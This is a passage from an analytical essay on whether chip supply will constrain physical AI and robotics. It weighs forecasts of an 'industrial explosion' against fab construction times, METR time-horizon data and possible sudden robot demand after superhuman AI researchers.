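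Others expect much faster change. A commenter on Todd's post on the forum LessWrong guessed that companies would make a billion humanoids a year within about a year of superintelligence. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a podcast from the research group Forethought, Davidson and MacAskill discuss an "industrial explosion", in which AI and robots build more factories and robots at an accelerating rate. They expect AI to direct human workers first and robots to reproduce themselves later, and they consider the case for the physical economy doubling every week. The podcast's summary lists natural resources as a limit but does not mention chips. Fabs now take two to three years to build, so chip supply would limit weekly doubling unless AI made construction much faster or found another way to compute.

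Some people in the chip industry expect physical AI to grow slowly. Semiconductor Engineering's *Physical AI Chip Sales Won’t Rival GenAI Anytime Soon* forecasts that cars with self-driving as capable as Waymo's will still be a niche in 2035, mainly robotaxis. If so, they will need little of the world's chip supply for years.

### Objections

The three senses of arrival may be connected. Robots at work collect data that developers can use to improve them, so a chip shortage that limits use at scale could also delay reliability. This is most plausible for driving, where rare events matter and companies learn from large fleets. It is less of a problem for manual work, because people wearing cheap recording devices can collect data without robots.

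A shortage could also leave fewer teams trying new ideas. Students and startups are least able to afford a Jetson module that has nearly doubled in price, and some of them might have made the next breakthrough. But the first demonstration needs so few chips that a government or a large company could solve this problem cheaply.

Software may also have a smaller lead than METR's results suggest. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts extrapolated from METR's data with OpenAI's and Google's figures for AI use inside their own companies. At an 80% success rate, the forecast time horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, a factor of 33 is about a year and a half of progress, or more if horizons on real work grow more slowly, as Naam argues. Allocation could change the order more easily if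 the lead were smaller, but a few weeks' advantage for data centers would still rarely be enough.

The most serious objection is that demand for robots could rise suddenly. Lifland and colleagues now forecast that AI will outperform the best human AI researchers at some point in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. If such a system solved the remaining software problems in robotics in 2028, buyers could want millions of robots before chipmakers had planned for that demand. Most of the fabs that could supply chips for those robots by 2030 are already under construction, and data-center companies may have reserved much of their output by then.
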